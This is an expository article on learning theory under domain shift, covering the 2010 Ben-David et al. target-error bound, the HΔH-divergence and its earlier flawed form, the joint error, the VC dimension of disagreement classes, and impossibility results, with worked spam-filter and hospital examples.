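# Bounds on Target Error Under Domain Shift and the Role of the Number of Training Domains

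## What does it mean to bound error on a new domain?

A classifier is a rule that sorts inputs into classes, such as emails into spam or not spam, or scans into healthy or diseased. In machine learning, an algorithm chooses the rule using examples labeled with the correct class. The usual theory of why this works assumes that these examples and later inputs come from the same population, but often they do not. This mismatch is called domain shift, and it can cause a classifier to make far more mistakes than its performance on the training data suggests. The goal of the theory of learning under domain shift is to bound, in advance, how many more mistakes the classifier will make.

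Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, use the example of a spam filter that is trained on a large collection of labelled email from current users and then has to work for a new user. People mostly agree about what counts as spam, so the old email should help. But every user receives a different mix of mail, so the filter's error rate on the old email differs from its error rate on the new user's. A bound on the new user's error is a provable upper limit, expressed in quantities that the learner can measure or is willing to assume.

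### Domains, hypotheses and errors

A domain, in the 2010 paper, is a pair: a distribution $D$ over inputs, and a labelling function $f$ that gives, for each input $x$, the probability that its label is 1. Where everybody agrees about a message, $f(x)$ is 0 or 1. Where half the users would call a newsletter spam, it is one half. A hypothesis $h$ is a candidate classifier, a function that outputs 0 or 1 for every input. Its error on a domain is the probability that it mislabels a random input:

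$$\varepsilon_D(h) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\,|h(x) - f(x)|.$$

The labelled training data come from the source domain, but the goal is low error on the target domain. A hypothesis $h$ has error $\varepsilon_S(h)$ on the source domain and $\varepsilon_T(h)$ on the target domain.

These are true errors, averages over every email the distribution could produce, and nobody observes them. We can instead compute the empirical error $\hat\varepsilon(h)$, the fraction of mistakes on a sample of $m$ labelled examples. A filter that gets 30 of 1,000 emails wrong has an empirical error of 3%.

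The learner also needs a set of candidate rules, fixed before training, called the hypothesis class $H$. For example, $H$ might contain every rule that adds up weights for the words in a message and compares the total with a cut-off. The standard training method, empirical risk minimization (ERM), chooses the rule in $H$ with the lowest average error (also called "risk") on the training data, pooled across domains if there are several.

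### From a sample to a guarantee

Take a single hypothesis, fixed before anyone looks at the sample, and forget about the second domain for now. Each email is either a mistake or not, like the toss of a biased coin. The empirical error is the average of $m$ such tosses, and its expected value is the true error. An inequality that Wassily Hoeffding proved in 1963 limits how far such an average can stray:

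$$\Pr\bigl(|\hat\varepsilon(h) - \varepsilon(h)| \ge t\bigr) \le 2e^{-2mt^2}.$$

Setting the right-hand side equal to a small number $\delta$ and solving for $t$ gives a high-probability bound. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$|\hat\varepsilon(h) - \varepsilon(h)| \le \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

For 1,000 emails and $\delta = 0.05$, the gap is at most 4.3 percentage points. For 10,000 emails it is at most 1.4, so ten times the data shrinks this limit by a factor of about three. The 95% refers to the random draw of the sample, meaning the bound fails for at most one sample in twenty.

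This argument fails for a hypothesis chosen by ERM, because ERM chooses it after seeing the sample. If 1,000 filters label mail by tossing a coin and are all tested on the same ten emails, each has a true error of 50%, but the chance that at least one gets all ten right is about 62%. ERM would then choose a filter with zero error on the sample, even though its true error is 50%.

The repair is to demand that the empirical error be close to the true error for every member of $H$ at once. The union bound makes this easy when $H$ is finite. It is the elementary fact that the probability of at least one of several bad events is no more than the sum of their probabilities, so Hoeffding's failure probability simply gets multiplied by $|H|$, the number of hypotheses. Kouw and Loog (2018), in *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning*, give the result in this form: with probability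 at least $1-\delta$, for every $h$ in $H$,

$$\varepsilon(h) \le \hat\varepsilon(h) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln|H| + \ln(2/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

With 10,000 emails, the gap is 3.0 points for a million hypotheses and 1.4 points for one. The gap grows slowly with the number of hypotheses because it depends on $|H|$ only through its logarithm.

Write $t$ for the square root, $\hat h$ for the hypothesis that ERM picks and $h^*$ for the truly best one in $H$. The same argument also limits the gap in the other direction, and a guarantee for ERM follows in three steps:

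$$\varepsilon(\hat h) \le \hat\varepsilon(\hat h) + t \le \hat\varepsilon(h^*) + t \le \varepsilon(h^*) + 2t.$$

The middle step holds because ERM chooses $\hat h$ to minimize empirical error. The guarantee is only that the error of $\hat h$ is close to that of the best rule in $H$, so if every rule in $H$ is poor, $\hat h$ is poor too.

Rules that weight words form an infinite class, so the union bound gives no finite bound on their error. But even an infinite class can label a given sample in only finitely many ways, and a bound can count these labellings instead of the rules. The VC (Vapnik-Chervonenkis) dimension $d$ is the size of the largest set of points that the class can label in every possible way. Suppose each email has a single score and the filter calls everything above some cut-off spam. Depending on the cut-off, it can label a single email either way. But given two emails with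 different scores, no cut-off marks only the lower-scoring one as spam, so $d = 1$.

Once $m$ exceeds $d$, the number of labellings that the class can produce grows roughly like $m^d$ rather than $2^m$. A term of roughly $d \ln m$ then replaces $\ln|H|$, and the gap is of order $\sqrt{d/m}$, up to constant and logarithmic factors.

Ben-David and colleagues tested their ideas on Amazon product reviews, using linear classifiers over the 1,600 most frequent words and word pairs, for which $d = 1{,}601$. Getting $\sqrt{d/m}$ down to 0.05 would take about 640,000 labelled reviews. They had 1,600 per product category, which they acknowledge is far too few for the bound to give meaningful numbers.

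Rademacher complexity measures the richness of a class in another way. For each example in the sample, toss a fair coin and write down $+1$ or $-1$. Then find the function in the class whose values line up best with these meaningless signs, and average over the tosses. For a class $F$ of functions and a sample $z_1, \dots, z_m$,

$$R(F) = \frac{1}{m}\,\mathbb{E}_\sigma \sup_{g \in F} \sum_{i=1}^m \sigma_i\, g(z_i).$$

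Let $F$ be the set of functions that record each hypothesis's mistakes, with 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. The largest amount by which any hypothesis's true error exceeds its empirical error is then, on average over samples, at most twice the expected value of $R(F)$. If the class can produce every pattern of mistakes on the sample, $R(F) = 1/2$ and the bound on the gap is 1, which is uninformative because error never exceeds 1. Unlike the VC dimension $d$, $R(F)$ depends on the data at hand, so it can be small on easy data even when $d$ is large.

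### The step that needs a shared distribution

Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average is likely to be from its expected value. If the emails come from the source domain, that expected value is $\varepsilon_S(h)$, and no later step in the argument replaces it with $\varepsilon_T(h)$. The union bound, the VC dimension and Rademacher complexity extend the guarantee from one hypothesis to many, but it still applies only to source error. Kouw and Loog explain that the standard bound does not hold across domains because the inequality covers only deviations from the true risk in the domain that produced the sample.

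Writing the target error as a sum shows what is missing:

$$\varepsilon_T(h) = \hat\varepsilon_S(h) + \underbrace{\varepsilon_S(h) - \hat\varepsilon_S(h)}_{\text{sampling gap}} + \underbrace{\varepsilon_T(h) - \varepsilon_S(h)}_{\text{domain gap}}.$$

More source data shrinks the sampling gap but not the domain gap. Suppose a filter blocks every message that contains the word "invoice", and its only mistakes are blocking genuine invoices. These make up 2% of current users' mail but 30% of the mail of a new user, who is a bookkeeper. With ten million training emails, the estimate of the source error would be within 0.04 percentage points of 2%, but the filter would still wrongly block 30% of the bookkeeper's mail.

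In this example the mix of inputs changes but the labelling rule does not, which is called covariate shift. The rule can also change, as when the new user wants the newsletters that everyone else reports. This is concept shift, and it cannot be detected from source labels and unlabelled target mail. The 2010 theory allows both kinds of shift, and its bound uses two quantities to account for the gap between domains. The HΔH-divergence compares how often pairs of hypotheses disagree on each domain. The joint error λ is the smallest sum of source and target error that any single hypothesis achieves.

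### What the learner may see

How well anyone can control the domain gap depends on the data available before the classifier is deployed. Three settings are common in the literature.

| Setting | Labelled training data | Target data during training |
|---|---|---|
| One source, known target | One domain | Unlabelled inputs, sometimes a few labels |
| Several sources, known target | $k$ domains, each with its own inputs and labelling rule | Unlabelled inputs, sometimes a few labels |
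| Several sources, unseen target | $k$ domains | None |

Learning for a known target is called domain adaptation, whether there is one source or many. Unlabelled target data are useful because they let the learner compare two inboxes before the new user has marked any messages. Kouw and Loog give the medical example of a hospital that installs a new MRI scanner whose images look different from those of other scanners. The hospital soon has plenty of new images, but annotating them takes a radiologist's time.

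With several sources, the learner can also treat each current user as a separate domain and give more weight to those whose mail resembles the new user's. The weighted mixture may match the target better than any one source does.

When the target is unseen, the problem becomes domain generalization. The filter has to be finished before the new user opens an account. In *Generalizing to Unseen Domains*, Wang, Lan and colleagues (2021) give the example of a model that trains on sketches, cartoons and paintings and then has to classify photographs. No one can measure the distance to a target without data from it, so any useful guarantee has to assume how the training and target domains are related. In *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025) assume that the domains are independent draws from a meta-distribution, a distribution over domains, and that some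 hypothesis in $H$ does reasonably well on all of them.

### Counting examples and counting domains

Training on several domains involves two sample sizes, the number of training domains $k$ and the number of labelled examples from each domain $n$. When every domain contributes equally, the total number of examples is $m = kn$. Dwork and colleagues define domain sample complexity as the number of training domains a learner needs to reach a stated guarantee on new domains, whereas ordinary sample complexity counts examples.

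Having many records from one hospital does not make up for having data from few hospitals. Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu (2026), in *Rural Readiness*, ask how diagnostic tools from well-funded research centres could serve rural patients whose own clinics have little data. A tool built at one hospital can do much worse at another, which they call the Harvard-Stanford problem. The reasons include differences in how staff collect specimens, which batch of chemicals the laboratory used, and patients' diets, environments and genes. Every record from one hospital reflects the same equipment, procedures and patient population, so even a million records give no information about how hospitals vary, although they give a great deal about how patients vary within that hospital.

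Suppose a fixed classifier has 5% error at half of all hospitals and 35% at the other half, for an average of 20%. A million records from one randomly chosen hospital give an estimate very close to either 5% or 35%. Both are 15 points from the average, and more records from the same hospital would not close that gap. With 100 records from each of 100 randomly chosen hospitals, a hundredth of the data, the standard error of the estimated average is about 1.5 points. Hoeffding's inequality also applies to the average across hospitals, but the independent draws are then the hospitals, and the first sample contained only one.

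Learning bounds can show the same asymmetry. Wang and colleagues observe that one early bound on average error over random domains generally gets worse when a single domain with $kn$ examples replaces $k$ domains with $n$ examples each.

A large $k$ is not enough by itself, though. *Rural Readiness* points out that if all the observed populations are identical and the unobserved one is markedly different, there is little reason to expect what was learned to carry over. A hundred hospitals that serve the same kind of patient with the same machines may be little better than one. The random draw in the example above rules this out, but real collections of hospitals are seldom random draws.

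### Three meanings of "adversarial"

The word "adversarial" turns up all over this literature with three unrelated senses.

Adversarial risk is the error measured when an attacker may alter each input, within a set limit, before the classifier labels it. An input counts as an error if any permitted change causes a mistake. For example, a spammer might write "inv0ice" to get past a spam filter.

When domains are chosen adversarially, an opponent picks the training and test domains instead of drawing them at random from a meta-distribution. This is a worst-case assumption about where the data come from, but the opponent does not alter individual inputs. The opponent chooses whose mail the filter trains on and whose inbox it must then protect, but does not rewrite any email.

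In domain-adversarial training, the learner trains a representation (a re-encoding of the inputs) so that a second classifier cannot predict which domain an input came from. The "adversary" is this second classifier, which is part of the training procedure rather than an outside attacker.

Even within the field, researchers use the same term for different things. In *Rural Readiness*, Dwork and colleagues use "adversarial domain generalization" to mean learning with adversarially chosen domains, but they note that other researchers already use the phrase for methods that align features across source domains.

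## How does the 2010 bound connect source error to target error?

In domain adaptation, the learner can use unlabelled inputs from both domains to try to bound the domain gap $\varepsilon_T(h) - \varepsilon_S(h)$ by the difference between the two input distributions. The bound depends on how one measures that difference. The measure in the 2010 paper was developed over several papers, starting in 2004, and one of them contains a slight error in the measure.

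### A bound from total variation

The textbook measure is total variation, also known as the $L_1$ divergence:

$$d_1(D_S, D_T) = 2 \sup_{B} \bigl|\Pr_{D_S}[B] - \Pr_{D_T}[B]\bigr|,$$

where $B$ ranges over all measurable sets of inputs. It is 0 for identical distributions and 2 for distributions that never produce the same input. Write $\varepsilon_D(h, g) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}|h(x) - g(x)|$ for how often $h$ disagrees with any other function $g$ on domain $D$, so that $\varepsilon_S(h) = \varepsilon_S(h, f_S)$. Theorem 1 of Ben-David and colleagues holds for every hypothesis $h$:

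$$\varepsilon_T(h) \le \varepsilon_S(h) + d_1(D_S, D_T) + \min\bigl\{\mathbb{E}_{D_S}|f_S - f_T|,\ \mathbb{E}_{D_T}|f_S - f_T|\bigr\}.$$

The proof adds and subtracts $\varepsilon_S(h, f_T)$, the error that $h$ would have if the target's rule labelled the source's inputs:

$$\varepsilon_T(h) = \varepsilon_S(h) + \bigl[\varepsilon_S(h, f_T) - \varepsilon_S(h, f_S)\bigr] + \bigl[\varepsilon_T(h, f_T) - \varepsilon_S(h, f_T)\bigr].$$

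Only the labelling rule changes in the first bracket, so its value is at most the average difference between the two rules. The second bracket is at most $d_1$ because only the input distribution changes. Half of $d_1$ would be enough, since extra mistakes can come only from inputs that are more likely in the target, and those account for half of the total difference. Subtracting $\varepsilon_T(h, f_S)$ instead gives the same bound with the rules compared on target inputs, and the theorem uses the smaller of the two average differences.

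Theorem 1 is hard to use, partly because nobody can estimate $d_1$ from samples without further assumptions. Kifer, Ben-David and Gehrke (2004) ran into this problem in *Detecting Change in Data Streams*, where they wanted to test whether a data stream had changed. They cite a result of Batu and co-authors for inputs with $N$ possible values. For any test, there are pairs of distributions with a total variation of at least 1/3 that the test is very unlikely to tell apart from fewer than about $N^{2/3}$ samples. For a billion possible inputs, that is on the order of a million samples. For real-valued inputs, no finite number is enough.

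Total variation also counts differences that are irrelevant to every hypothesis in $H$. Kifer and colleagues describe two distributions that differ only on numbers whose ninth decimal digit is 5. Their total variation is 0.2, but if no hypothesis in $H$ depends on the ninth decimal digit, adding 20 percentage points to an error bound for this difference would make no sense.

### Counting only the differences that hypotheses can detect

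Kifer and colleagues replaced the set of all events with a collection $\mathcal{A}$ of events that the user cares about. Someone monitoring pollution across a region might choose rectangles or circles on the map. The $\mathcal{A}$-distance is

$$d_{\mathcal{A}}(D, D') = 2 \sup_{A \in \mathcal{A}} \bigl|\Pr_{D}[A] - \Pr_{D'}[A]\bigr|.$$

If the inputs are real numbers and $\mathcal{A}$ contains every set of the form "all values below $x$", $d_{\mathcal{A}}$ is twice the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic, a classical measure of how far apart two samples are. When $\mathcal{A}$ has finite VC dimension, the number of samples needed to estimate $d_{\mathcal{A}}$ depends on that dimension, not on the number of possible inputs.

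In *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation* (2006), Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues let the hypothesis class supply the collection. Each $h$ in $H$ picks out the set of inputs that it labels 1. Using those sets as $\mathcal{A}$ gives the H-divergence:

$$d_H(D_S, D_T) = 2 \sup_{h \in H} \bigl|\Pr_{D_S}[h(x) = 1] - \Pr_{D_T}[h(x) = 1]\bigr|.$$

Without the sampling terms, the bound is $\varepsilon_T(h) \le \varepsilon_S(h) + d_H(D_S, D_T) + \lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the joint error. For spam filters, $d_H(D_S, D_T)$ is twice the largest difference between the two domains in the share of mail that any one filter would block.

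The 2006 bound is false for some classes $H$. Suppose $H$ contains two filters, one that blocks every message with a link and one that blocks every message with an attachment. In the source domain, half the messages have both a link and an attachment, and half have neither. In the target domain, half have only a link and half have only an attachment. Each filter blocks half the messages in each domain, so $d_H = 0$. Now let spam be exactly the messages with links, in both domains. The link filter makes no errors, so $\lambda = 0$. The attachment filter also has zero source error, so the 2006 bound on its target error is zero, but it misclassifies every target message.

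The proof had gone astray where it needed the probability that two hypotheses disagree. It bounded the change in that probability by $d_H$, but the set of inputs on which two filters disagree need not be a set that any single filter blocks. Blitzer, Crammer and colleagues repaired this in *Learning Bounds for Domain Adaptation* (2007), describing their version as the earlier theorem with "a small correction". They compared the domains on disagreement sets directly. The symmetric difference class HΔH contains one function for every pair $h, h'$ in $H$, equal to 1 where the two disagree and 0 where they agree. Its divergence is

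$$d_{H\Delta H}(D_S, D_T) = 2 \sup_{h, h' \in H} \bigl|\varepsilon_S(h, h') - \varepsilon_T(h, h')\bigr|.$$

The link and attachment filters never disagree on source mail and always disagree on target mail, so the HΔH-divergence is 2. The corrected bound uses half of this and correctly allows a target error of up to 1. The uncorrected form, with the plain H-divergence, still appears in *Domain-Adversarial Neural Networks* (2014), which turned the theory into a training method.

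### The joint error

Let $h^*$ now stand for the ideal joint hypothesis, the member of $H$ with the lowest sum of source and target error. Then

$$\lambda = \varepsilon_S(h^*) + \varepsilon_T(h^*).$$

The divergence uses no labels, so $\lambda$ has to account for how the labelling rules relate. Suppose a new user receives the same mix of mail as everyone else but wants exactly the mail that others report as spam, and reports the mail that others want. Any filter with source error $e$ then has target error $1 - e$. The two errors always sum to 1, so $\lambda = 1$ and the bound is vacuous, even though the divergence is 0. A classifier trained on the source labels in the ordinary way fails on this user, although Blitzer and colleagues point out that those labels still contain all the information about the target rule, because one could flip them.

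Unlike the term for the labelling rules in Theorem 1, $\lambda$ also depends on $H$. If $f_S$ and $f_T$ are identical but too complicated for any rule in $H$ to fit well, $\lambda$ is large. The learner cannot detect a large $\lambda$ from its training data. In single-domain learning, high training error on a large sample reveals that a class fits the labelling rule badly. Across domains, as Ben-David and colleagues noted in 2006, some $h$ in $H$ can match the labelling rule perfectly on source inputs even though every rule in $H$ is far from it on target inputs. Estimating $\lambda$ requires target labels, and a learner with enough of those would have little need for the source data. The bound therefore relies on the assumption that $\lambda$ is small.

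### Theorem 2 and its proof

The main result for one source and one target combines these pieces. Let $H$ have VC dimension $d$, and let $U_S$ and $U_T$ be unlabelled samples of $m'$ inputs from each domain. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, for every $h$ in $H$,

$$\varepsilon_T(h) \le \varepsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\hat d_{H\Delta H}(U_S, U_T) + 4\sqrt{\frac{2d \ln(2m') + \ln(2/\delta)}{m'}} + \lambda.$$

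Here $\hat d_{H\Delta H}$ is the divergence between the two samples, computed from observed frequencies instead of probabilities. The bound uses the true source error, so a learner who knows only the training error must also add the gap between the two errors that comes from sampling the labelled data.

The proof needs only the triangle inequality for classification error, which is $\varepsilon(f_1, f_2) \le \varepsilon(f_1, f_3) + \varepsilon(f_3, f_2)$ for any three labelling functions on one domain. It holds because if $f_1$ and $f_2$ label an input differently, $f_3$ must differ from at least one of them on that input. Each step below loosens the bound, by an amount that can be stated exactly when the labelling functions are deterministic.

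**Go through the ideal hypothesis on the target.** By the triangle inequality,

$$\varepsilon_T(h) \le \varepsilon_T(h^*) + \varepsilon_T(h, h^*).$$

This step replaces the unknown target labels with the predictions of $h^*$. The right side exceeds the left side by twice the probability that $h^*$ is wrong on a target input and $h$ is right.

**Move the disagreement to the source.** Adding and subtracting $\varepsilon_S(h, h^*)$ gives

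$$\varepsilon_T(h, h^*) \le \varepsilon_S(h, h^*) + \bigl|\varepsilon_T(h, h^*) - \varepsilon_S(h, h^*)\bigr|.$$

Taking the absolute value does not loosen the bound if $h$ and $h^*$ disagree more often on the target than on the source. If they disagree less often on the target, the difference is negative, and replacing it with its absolute value makes the bound looser.

**Replace one pair with the worst pair.** Since $h$ and $h^*$ both belong to $H$, the definition of the divergence gives

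$$\bigl|\varepsilon_T(h, h^*) - \varepsilon_S(h, h^*)\bigr| \le \tfrac{1}{2} d_{H\Delta H}(D_S, D_T).$$

The learner does not know $h^*$, so the bound has to take the worst case over all pairs of classifiers. This can make the bound much looser, because the pair that best separates the domains may consist of two useless classifiers that no training method would choose.

**Return to the source labels.** A second use of the triangle inequality, this time on the source, gives

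$$\varepsilon_S(h, h^*) \le \varepsilon_S(h) + \varepsilon_S(h^*).$$

The excess is twice the probability that $h$ and $h^*$ are both wrong on the same source input. They agree on such an input, so the left side does not count it, while the right side counts it twice.

**Collect the terms.** The two errors of $h^*$ add up to $\lambda$:

$$\varepsilon_T(h) \le \varepsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2} d_{H\Delta H}(D_S, D_T) + \lambda.$$

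The argument so far involves nothing random. Swapping the source and target domains throughout shows that the target error can fall below the source error by at most the same amount.

Replacing the true divergence with its estimate $\hat d_{H\Delta H}$ adds the square-root term to the bound, which then holds only with probability $1 - \delta$.

These steps need not loosen the bound for the filter that blocks every message containing "invoice". Suppose $H$ also contains a filter that makes no errors for either the current users or the bookkeeper, so that $\lambda = 0$. The two filters then disagree exactly where the invoice filter errs, on 2% of source messages and 30% of target messages, so half the divergence is at least 0.28. If no other pair in $H$ has a disagreement rate that changes by more between source and target, the bound before estimation is $0.02 + 0.28 = 0.30$, which equals the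 target error.

The bound is looser when the ideal hypothesis makes mistakes. If $h = h^*$, with 5% error in each domain and no divergence, then $\lambda = 0.10$ and the bound is 15%, three times the true error. The extra ten points come from the step that returns to the source labels. That step bounds the disagreement between $h$ and $h^*$ on the source by the sum of their source errors, which is 10%, even though the two are identical and never disagree.

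### Reading the divergence off a classifier

A supremum over all pairs of hypotheses sounds impossible to compute, but a divergence of this kind is really a classification error in disguise. Pool the two unlabelled samples and label each input by the domain it came from, 1 for source and 0 for target. Then look for the $h$ in $H$ that predicts these labels best. Lemma 2 of the 2010 paper relates its error to the H-divergence between the samples. If $\mathrm{err}(h)$ is the fraction of pooled inputs that $h$ assigns to the wrong domain, then

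$$\hat d_H(U_S, U_T) = 2\Bigl(1 - 2\min_{h \in H} \mathrm{err}(h)\Bigr).$$

With source and target samples of equal size, $2\,\mathrm{err}(h)$ is the fraction of source inputs that $h$ labels 0 plus the fraction of target inputs that it labels 1. So $1 - 2\,\mathrm{err}(h)$ is the fraction of source inputs labelled 1 minus the fraction of target inputs labelled 1. The best domain classifier maximizes this difference, and the H-divergence uses the difference's largest absolute value. These maxima are equal because the lemma assumes that $H$ contains the reverse of each of its rules, and reversing a rule flips the sign of the difference.

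The divergence is 0 when a domain classifier does no better than chance (50% error) and 2 when it separates the domains perfectly. At 25% error the divergence is 1, and half of that would add 50 percentage points to a bound on target error.

Ben-David and colleagues tried this in 2006 on a part-of-speech tagger, a program that marks words as nouns, verbs and so on. They trained it on 100 labelled sentences from the *Wall Street Journal* and applied it to biomedical abstracts, using half a million unlabelled words from each domain to estimate the divergence. They compared three ways of representing a word in its context: about 3 million yes-or-no features, a random projection of these to 200 dimensions, and a 200-dimensional representation from structural correspondence learning. That method describes features by how often they occur alongside "pivot" features that are common in both domains.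 The domain classifier's error in the table is calculated from the divergence using the formula above.

| Representation | Estimated divergence | Domain classifier's error | Training loss on source | Tagging error on target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original features | 1.796 | 5.1% | 0.003 | 25.3% |
| Random projection | 0.223 | 44.4% | 0.254 | 56.1% |
| Structural correspondence | 0.211 | 44.7% | 0.07 | 21.6% |

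The random projection made the two kinds of text hard to tell apart, but it also scrambled the information the tagger needed, and target error more than doubled. Structural correspondence learning had a similar divergence, a much lower training loss, and the lowest target error. The comparison supports looking at source error and divergence together. The values are poor numerical bounds, though. For the original features, half the divergence is 0.898, while the true target error was 0.253.

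Such estimates also don't guarantee a limit on target error. Finding the linear classifier with the fewest mistakes is computationally intractable in general, so researchers train one by minimizing a smoother loss. The trained classifier makes at least as many mistakes as the best one, so the divergence estimate can only be too low. Theorem 2 also needs a domain classifier from $HΔH$, and training one from $H$ usually misses some of the divergence. With the link and attachment filters, each member of $H$ has 50% error at telling the domains apart, while the rule "exactly one of link and attachment" is always right. Ben-David and colleagues acknowledged in 2010 that their estimate is a lower bound where the theorem requires an upper one.

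### An example with 100 cells

Let the inputs be numbers between 0 and 1, and let $H$ contain every rule that labels $x$ as 1 when $x \ge t$, for some cut-off $t$. Divide the interval into 100 cells of width 0.01, numbered from the left. The source distribution is uniform on the even-numbered cells, and the target distribution on the odd-numbered ones. In both domains the correct label is 1 when $x \ge 0.40$.

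The set of all even cells has probability 1 in the source and 0 in the target, so the total variation $d_1$ is 2. Theorem 1 then bounds the target error by the source error plus 2, and the sharper version, which uses half of $d_1$, bounds it by the source error plus 1. Both bounds are vacuous because the error can't exceed 1.

Two cut-offs $a < b$ disagree exactly on the inputs from $a$ up to $b$. As such an interval extends to the right, it takes in source and target probability by turns, 0.02 per cell. However long it gets, the two totals never differ by more than 0.02, and one whole cell achieves that difference. The HΔH-divergence is therefore $2 \times 0.02 = 0.04$. The cut-off 0.40 makes no mistakes in either domain, so $\lambda = 0$ and

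$$\varepsilon_T(h) \le \varepsilon_S(h) + 0.02.$$

No smaller constant would work, because the cut-off 0.41 has a source error of 0 and a target error of 2%. It errs only on cell 41, which contains no source inputs. In Lemma 2's terms, the best interval for telling the domains apart still has 49% error. With a million cells instead of 100, the total variation would still be 2, but the HΔH-divergence would fall to 0.000004. These small values also depend on $H$. If $H$ also contained the rules "label 1 on even cells" and "always label 0", that pair alone would raise the divergence to 2.

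All this assumes that the learner knows the divergence. Suppose that it has 10,000 unlabelled inputs from each domain and wants 95% confidence. With $d = 1$, $m' = 10{,}000$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the sampling term in Theorem 2 is

$$4\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(20{,}000) + \ln 40}{10{,}000}} = 4\sqrt{\frac{19.81 + 3.69}{10{,}000}} \approx 0.194.$$

The term for estimating the divergence therefore adds almost ten times as much to the bound as the divergence itself. Reducing this term to 0.02 would take about 1.3 million inputs per domain, even for such a simple class. For the linear classifiers on product reviews, with $d = 1{,}601$, the term is about 7 with 10,000 inputs per domain.

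Some of the 0.194 is slack. The paper's Lemma 1 bounds the estimation error of the whole divergence, but Theorem 2 uses only half the divergence, so half the term, 0.097, would be enough, although the printed theorem keeps the full term. The rest of the slack comes from guaranteeing the result for every possible pair of distributions. For cut-offs, half the HΔH-divergence between two samples of 10,000 from the same continuous distribution is typically just under 0.02.

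### Is the VC dimension of HΔH at most 2*d*?

The factor $2d$ in the sampling term comes from the claim that HΔH has at most twice the VC dimension of $H$. Ben-David and colleagues justify this claim by representing each disagreement set as a small network with two hidden units. The claim is correct for cut-offs, which have $d = 1$, because their disagreement sets are intervals and intervals have VC dimension 2.

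The VC dimension of $H\Delta H$ can exceed $2d$. Suppose $H$ consists of the rules that label 1 exactly the points on some line in the plane, so $d = 2$. Eleftheriou, Papadopoulos and Westhead (2025), in *Exact VC-Dimensions of Certain Geometric Set Systems*, prove that unions of two lines have VC dimension 5, which is more than $2d = 4$. Disagreement sets leave out the point where the lines cross, but they can also shatter five points. Suppose three of the points lie on one line and no other three are collinear. Any subset of the five is then the disagreement set of two lines. For all five, use the line through the three and the line through the other two. For four that include only two of the collinear three, pair each of those two with one of the others. The remaining subsets work too, since a line can also pass through a single point or miss them all. $H\Delta H$ therefore has VC dimension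 at least 5.

A counting argument gives the correct general bound on the VC dimension of HΔH. The labels that two hypotheses give to $n$ points determine where they disagree, so the number of disagreement patterns is at most the square of the number of labellings that $H$ can produce. A standard lemma limits those labellings to $(en/d)^d$ once $n \ge d$. HΔH can therefore produce all $2^n$ patterns only if $2^n \le (en/d)^{2d}$. This fails once $n$ exceeds about $9.4d$, so the VC dimension is at most about $9.4d$. Blumer and co-authors proved a similar bound, now the usual textbook result, for unions of $k$ sets in 1989. *VC-Dimension of Distance-Ball Classifiers in Geometric Machine Learning* (2026) states it explicitly as $2k\log_2(3k)$ times the original dimension, or about $10.3d$ for two sets. *Better Diameter Algorithms for Bounded VC-dimension Graphs and Geometric Intersection Graphs*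 (2023) adapts the counting proof to symmetric differences, with a cruder bound of order $d \log d$, and describes the result as folklore.

Mistakes of this kind are common. Csikós, Kupavskii and Mustafa (2018), in *Optimal Bounds on the VC-dimension*, report that several papers in learning theory wrongly assumed that combining $k$ sets multiplies the VC-dimension by at most a constant times $k$. They prove that an extra factor of $\log k$ is unavoidable, even for half-spaces in four or more dimensions.

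Theorem 2 does not need $10.3d$ in place of $2d$, a change that would raise the sampling term in the 100-cell example from 0.19 to 0.41. The estimate of Kifer and colleagues depends on the number of patterns a class can produce on the $2m'$ pooled points, and it uses the VC dimension only to bound that number. $H$ produces at most about $(2m')^d$ labellings, so HΔH produces at most about $(2m')^{2d}$ patterns. The logarithm of this bound is $2d\ln(2m')$, the term already in the theorem.

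## When is a small divergence not enough?

The learner can estimate the source error and the divergence from its training data, but no algorithm can do the same for the joint error λ, because two target domains can produce identical training data and have very different values of λ.

### Two targets that look the same

In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) built such a pair from $2N$ points numbered in order along a line. The source distribution is uniform on the odd-numbered points and the target distribution on the even-numbered ones. $H$ again contains the cut-off rules, which label $x$ as 1 when $x \ge t$. Every source point has label 0. The target points all have label 0 in target A and label 1 in target B.

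As in the 100-cell example, source and target alternate, so the HΔH-divergence is only $2/N$ for both targets. For target A, a cut-off above all the points makes no mistakes in either domain, so $\lambda = 0$. For target B, the best cut-off is just after some source point, say the $j$-th. It then gets $N - j$ source points and $j - 1$ target points wrong, so $\lambda = 1 - 1/N$.

With $N = 1{,}000$, the divergence is 0.002 for both targets, but λ is 0 for one and 0.999 for the other. The learner sees the same data in both cases, odd points with label 0 and even points with no label, so any estimate of λ from these data is off by at least 0.499 for at least one target. From the source labels, the learner can conclude only that λ is at least the lowest source error in $H$, which is 0 here.

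This matters when someone uses the bound as a certificate, a number computed before deployment that the target error cannot exceed. The rule "always 0" has no source error, and half the divergence is 0.001. A user who left out λ would certify an error of at most 0.1%, but the rule gets every input wrong on target B. The data support only the claim that the error is at most 0.1% plus λ. Estimating λ requires target labels, and anyone who has those could test the classifier on them directly.

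### Which assumptions are enough?

Ben-David and colleagues considered three assumptions that might guarantee that a learner without target labels gets close to the lowest target error in $H$ with high probability: the labelling rule is the same in both domains (covariate shift), the HΔH-divergence is small, and λ is small. By the 2010 bound, a small divergence and a small λ are enough together, but covariate shift combined with only one of them is not.

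The example of points on a line shows that a shared labelling rule and a small divergence are not enough. The source and target have no points in common, so a single rule can give label 0 to the odd points and either label to the even ones. Covariate shift therefore holds for both targets. Any classifier's errors on A and B sum to 1, because every target point has label 0 in one and label 1 in the other, so at least one of the errors is 50% or more. Since A and B generate identical samples, for every learner there is one of these targets on which its error is at least 50% with probability at least one half. More data does not help, even though $H$ contains a perfect rule for each target. The theorem extends this to any class whose VC dimension is much smaller than the number of possible inputs.

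Ben-David and colleagues note that the phenomenon would persist even if the domains overlapped, with the source giving every target point some tiny probability. A learner with an ordinary-sized sample would almost never draw those points. Covariate shift guarantees only that identical inputs have identical labels, which is little help when the learner rarely sees the same input twice.

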